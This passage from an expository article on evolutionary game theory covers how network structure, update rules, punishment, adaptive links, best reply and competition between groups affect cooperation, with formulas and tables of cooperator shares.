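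In the assortment model, by contrast, individuals play with their own type but compete with everyone, so a cooperator's help does not go disproportionately to its competitors.

### Other payoffs and changing rules

With other payoffs, a network can produce mixtures or bistability where random meetings would not. The table applies the corrections for k = 3 to two other prisoner's dilemmas that Ohtsuki and Nowak use as examples and to a snowdrift game with b = 1.2 and c = 1. The entries are long-run shares of cooperators.

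| Game | Well-mixed | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 8, R = 5, P = 1, S = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| T = 16, R = 15, P = 8, S = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% from above 71%, otherwise 0% |
| Snowdrift | 29% | 0% | 57% | 93% |

In the snowdrift game, birth-death updating reduces cooperation when b/c is below 1.5 and increases it when b/c is above 1.5, whatever the number of neighbours. Death-birth updating and imitation always favour cooperators in this game under weak selection. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli ran simulations with a rule equivalent to pairwise comparison and found that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game.

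Networks can also stabilise cycles. In one rock-scissors-paper game, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that a well-mixed population spirals outwards. On a network with k = 3, it still spirals outwards under birth-death updating, but it spirals inwards under the other two rules. Zero-sum games are an exception, because the correction is then proportional to the original payoffs and changes only the speed of the dynamics.

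*Evolutionary dynamics under periodic switching of update rules on regular networks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) models populations in which everyone alternates between update rules on a fixed schedule. In the donation game, each rule changes the log odds of cooperation at a constant rate, so the outcome depends on the average of these rates, weighted by the time spent under each rule. With k = 4, b = 2 and c = 0.2, the rate is 0.34w under imitation and −0.27w under pairwise comparison. Cooperators take over if the population spends less than about 56 percent of its time on pairwise comparison.

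### How far the derivation reaches

The equation assumes that selection is weak, so that strategies form clusters through nearly random copying before payoffs have much effect. It also assumes a very large network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least three. Ohtsuki and Nowak also use pair approximation, which tracks how often each pair of strategies occurs between neighbours but assumes that an individual two links away has no direct influence. This is exact on an infinite tree and works well on large random networks, where short loops are rare. It is less reliable on square grids and friendship networks, which have many short loops.

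Ohtsuki, Hauert and their colleagues tested the rule b/c > k in simulations with 100 and 500 individuals at w = 0.01, running each case a million times to estimate a single cooperator's fixation probability. The simulations covered grids, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many neighbours. The rule was necessary but not sufficient, because b/c had to be somewhat larger than k for the probability to exceed 1/Z. The discrepancy was smaller in the larger population and largest on irregular networks with an average of ten neighbours. For individuals arranged in a ring (k = 2), direct calculation gives b/c > 2 under death-birth updating and b/c > 4 under imitation, as the general rules predict.

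Later work removes some of the restrictions. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that weak selection with birth-death updating never favours cooperation, wherever the cooperators start. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links of different strengths, provided that each individual's links add up to the same total, and replaces k with an effective number of neighbours.

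### Public goods games between neighbours

In the usual network version of the public goods game, each individual organises a game with its k neighbours. Each group therefore has N = k + 1 members, and each individual plays in k + 1 groups: its own and those organised by its neighbours. A contribution can benefit someone two links away, so looking only at pairs of neighbours misses part of the interaction.

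Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derive replicator equations for multiplayer games on regular graphs, allowing any number of strategies and any payoffs, linear or not. They treat each group as a unit and list every way k co-players can divide among the strategies, which gives 15 ways for four co-players and three strategies. They then average payoffs over these possibilities and find that, under pairwise comparison, a strategy's growth rate is proportional to the payoff of its users minus the payoff of their neighbours.

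For the linear public goods game this leads to

r > k + 1,

which is the well-mixed threshold r > N. The reason is the same as in the donation game. What contributors give to others reaches their neighbours as much as it reaches them, so it cancels, and only the return on their own contribution is left. A contributor pays (k + 1)c over all its groups and gets rc of this back.

Under death-birth updating the help no longer cancels. Repeating the calculation with lines of descent for competitors two links apart gives

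r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

With four neighbours, the threshold drops from 5 to about 3.6. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studies death-birth updating for multiplayer games more generally and finds that networks promote cooperation in a large class of them.

Wang and colleagues point out that the match between networks and well-mixed populations holds only for certain payoffs. In linear games with two strategies, it holds if one more cooperating co-player adds the same amount to a cooperator's payoff as to a defector's. The public goods game meets this condition, but the snowdrift game does not.

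The match also ends when players can punish. With k = 4, r = 3, c = 1 and a cost of α = 0.7 for each fine β, the outcomes are:

| Fine β | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Defection | Defection |
| 0.10 to 0.24 | Depends on the start | Defection |
| 0.24 to 4.63 | Depends on the start | Depends on the start |
| Above 4.63 | Depends on the start | Punishers and cooperators |

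In a well-mixed population, a few punishers cannot spread among defectors, whatever the fine. A network helps them when fines are larger, because punishers cluster, so they have fewer defectors to punish and a defector next to them pays several fines. When the fine is below 0.9, however, more starting points lead to defection on the network than in a well-mixed population, because punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff while its neighbours share the gains.

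If punishers instead pay a fixed fee into a fund, and defectors pay a fine whenever their group contains at least one punisher, the three types can cycle on the network. With the same numbers and a fine above 2.75, punishers replace defectors, cooperators who do not pay the fee replace punishers, and defectors replace those cooperators. In a well-mixed population, defectors win from every starting mix that includes all three types.

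### When selection is strong

The threshold r > k + 1 holds only while payoffs have little influence on copying. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, vary the noise in Fermi imitation on random networks with k = 4. In their version, each individual's payoff comes only from the game it organises. With high noise, cooperators take over above r = 5 and vanish below it. Without noise, the rule becomes "imitate the better", and cooperators survive alongside defectors from r = 2.5 upwards.

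Without noise, only the sign of a payoff difference matters, and payoffs change in steps of r/5. A cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector if the number of contributors in its group exceeds the number in the defector's group by more than 5/r. The cooperator's group therefore needs two more contributors when r is between 2.5 and 5, and three more when r is just below 2.5. This is why the simulated share of cooperators jumps at r = 2.5 and r = 5 and stays constant in between.

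A few defectors persist even above r = 5. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. Each of the two defectors now has another defector in its group and earns less than the cooperators around it, so one switches back to cooperating. These clusters of one or two defectors move across the network and merge when they meet. In a finite network, only one cluster eventually remains. A little noise can remove it, because a lone defector sometimes copies a cooperator by mistake.

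### Links that adapt

People can also drop partners who do not cooperate, a possibility that *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* explored in 2006. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and they gradually move towards the behaviour of those who earn more. Links adjust much faster than behaviour, and the strength of each link is the average of the two partners' levels of cooperation. Two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a full cooperator and a full defector have a link of strength 1/2, and two full defectors have no link.

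Suppose that a share x of the population starts with full cooperation and the rest with none. Per member of the population, a cooperator earns (b − c)x from other cooperators and loses c(1 − x)/2 to defectors, while a defector earns bx/2. Cooperators are ahead if

x > c/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1 this is 25 percent. As people imitate one another, their levels of cooperation converge. Once the levels are nearly equal, being slightly more cooperative raises a person's payoff only if b > 3c, which is when the stronger links are worth more than the cost of the extra help. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls if b ≥ 3c and the initial share of cooperators lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c).

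Some of the increase does not depend on payoffs, because cooperators have stronger links and so more people copy them. If half the population starts as cooperators and payoffs have no influence, everyone ends up at a cooperation level of 61 percent instead of 50. Nobody can become more cooperative than the most cooperative person at the start unless behaviour also changes at random. In a simulation with b = 4 and c = 1, these random changes led a population with adaptive links towards cooperation and one with fixed, equal links towards defection.

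Much of the model's result follows from its assumptions that even defectors strengthen their links with cooperators and that cooperators cannot refuse them. The model shows what happens when assortment is fast, but not whether people would form links this way.

### Best reply on a network

Networks help cooperators because players copy successful neighbours. If players choose best replies instead, the network doesn't help cooperators in the donation game. Whatever the neighbours do, defecting saves a player with k neighbours kc and doesn't change the help they receive, so everyone who reconsiders defects. In the linear public goods game where each player belongs to k + 1 overlapping groups, contributing is the best reply only if r > k + 1.

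When the best choice depends on what others do, the number of neighbours starts to matter. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) studies a snowdrift game with a third option, solving the problem alone. Two cooperators pay c each, a lone cooperator pays 2c, and solving the problem alone costs between c and 2c. Players usually choose the option with the highest payoff against their current neighbours.

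Consider a player with exactly one cooperating neighbour. Cooperating earns kb − (2k − 1)c, defecting earns b, and solving the problem alone earns k times b minus its cost. Cooperating is therefore best under two conditions:

| Neighbours | Benefit b must exceed | Cost of the solo option must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3c | 1.5c |
| 4 | 2.33c | 1.75c |
| 8 | 2.14c | 1.88c |

When players have fewer neighbours, cooperation can survive against a cheaper solo option, but it needs a larger benefit. Takesue's simulations largely agree with these thresholds when players make few mistakes, although at b > 3c on a square grid, cooperation can persist against solo options cheaper than the threshold predicts. Earlier simulations in which players imitate others found that networks widen the range of payoffs in which cooperators persist in this game.

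### Competition between groups

Groups of cooperators earn more than groups of defectors, so cooperation might last if groups compete with each other. In 2019 Daniel Cooney studied this with two nested replicator equations, extending an earlier model by Shishi Luo. Within each of many large groups, individuals meet at random and cooperators decline as usual. Groups also copy themselves at a rate equal to λ times their average payoff, and each copy replaces a random group.

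Let ρ(x) be the density of groups with a share x of cooperators. For the donation game,

∂ρ/∂t = ∂/∂x[cx(1 − x)ρ] + λρ[(b − c)x − m],

where m is the average payoff across all groups. The first term moves every group towards defection, and the second makes groups with above-average payoffs more common.

The outcome depends on the groups that start with almost no defectors. Suppose that the proportion of groups with a defector share below a small number ε is proportional to ε^θ. (If all values of x are equally common at the start, θ = 1.) Defectors in these groups multiply at rate c, so a group is still mostly cooperative at time t only if it started with a defector share below about e^(−ct). The proportion of such groups shrinks like e^(−θct). Meanwhile, each has produced e^(λ(b − c)t) copies. Cooperation lasts if the copying outpaces the shrinking:

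λ(b − c) > θc.

The long-run share of cooperators is then 1 − θc/[λ(b − c)]. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, cooperators persist only if λ, the strength of competition between groups, exceeds 0.5. Their long-run share is 50 percent at λ = 1 and 95 percent at λ = 10.

For the linear public goods game in random groups of N within each large group, the condition becomes λ(r − 1) > θ(1 − r/N). With N = 5, r = 3 and θ = 1, λ has to exceed only 0.2. For a general prisoner's dilemma it is

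λ(R − P) > θ(T − R).

The long-run average payoff is R − θ(T − R)/λ, which never exceeds R. It does not depend on P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector, because it depends on how fast defectors spread when nearly everyone cooperates. If T + S > 2R, a group with some defectors would earn more than R on average, but even very strong competition between groups does not bring the population to that optimum. Cooney calls this the shadow of lower-level selection.

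The starting distribution matters more here than in a single population. If some groups contain no defectors, those groups take over for any positive λ. If every group starts with at least 1 percent defectors, cooperation disappears however large λ is.

The update rule within groups also matters, because changing the speed of selection within groups shifts its balance with competition between groups. Under Fermi imitation with w = 1 and c = 1, defectors multiply at a rate of 0.46 instead of 1 in a nearly cooperative group, which lowers the threshold for λ by more than half. Under best reply, cooperation declines from the start even in groups without defectors. All groups then move towards defection together, and competition between them cannot sustain cooperation, however strong it is.

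Mutation within groups has the same effect. If individuals switch strategy at a rate of 0.01, every group, including those that start with only cooperators, approaches the same mixture of about 1 percent cooperators. Once the groups are alike, none has an advantage. This result requires groups so large that chance plays no part. Among small groups, chance keeps creating differences in the share of cooperators, and competition between groups can act on them.
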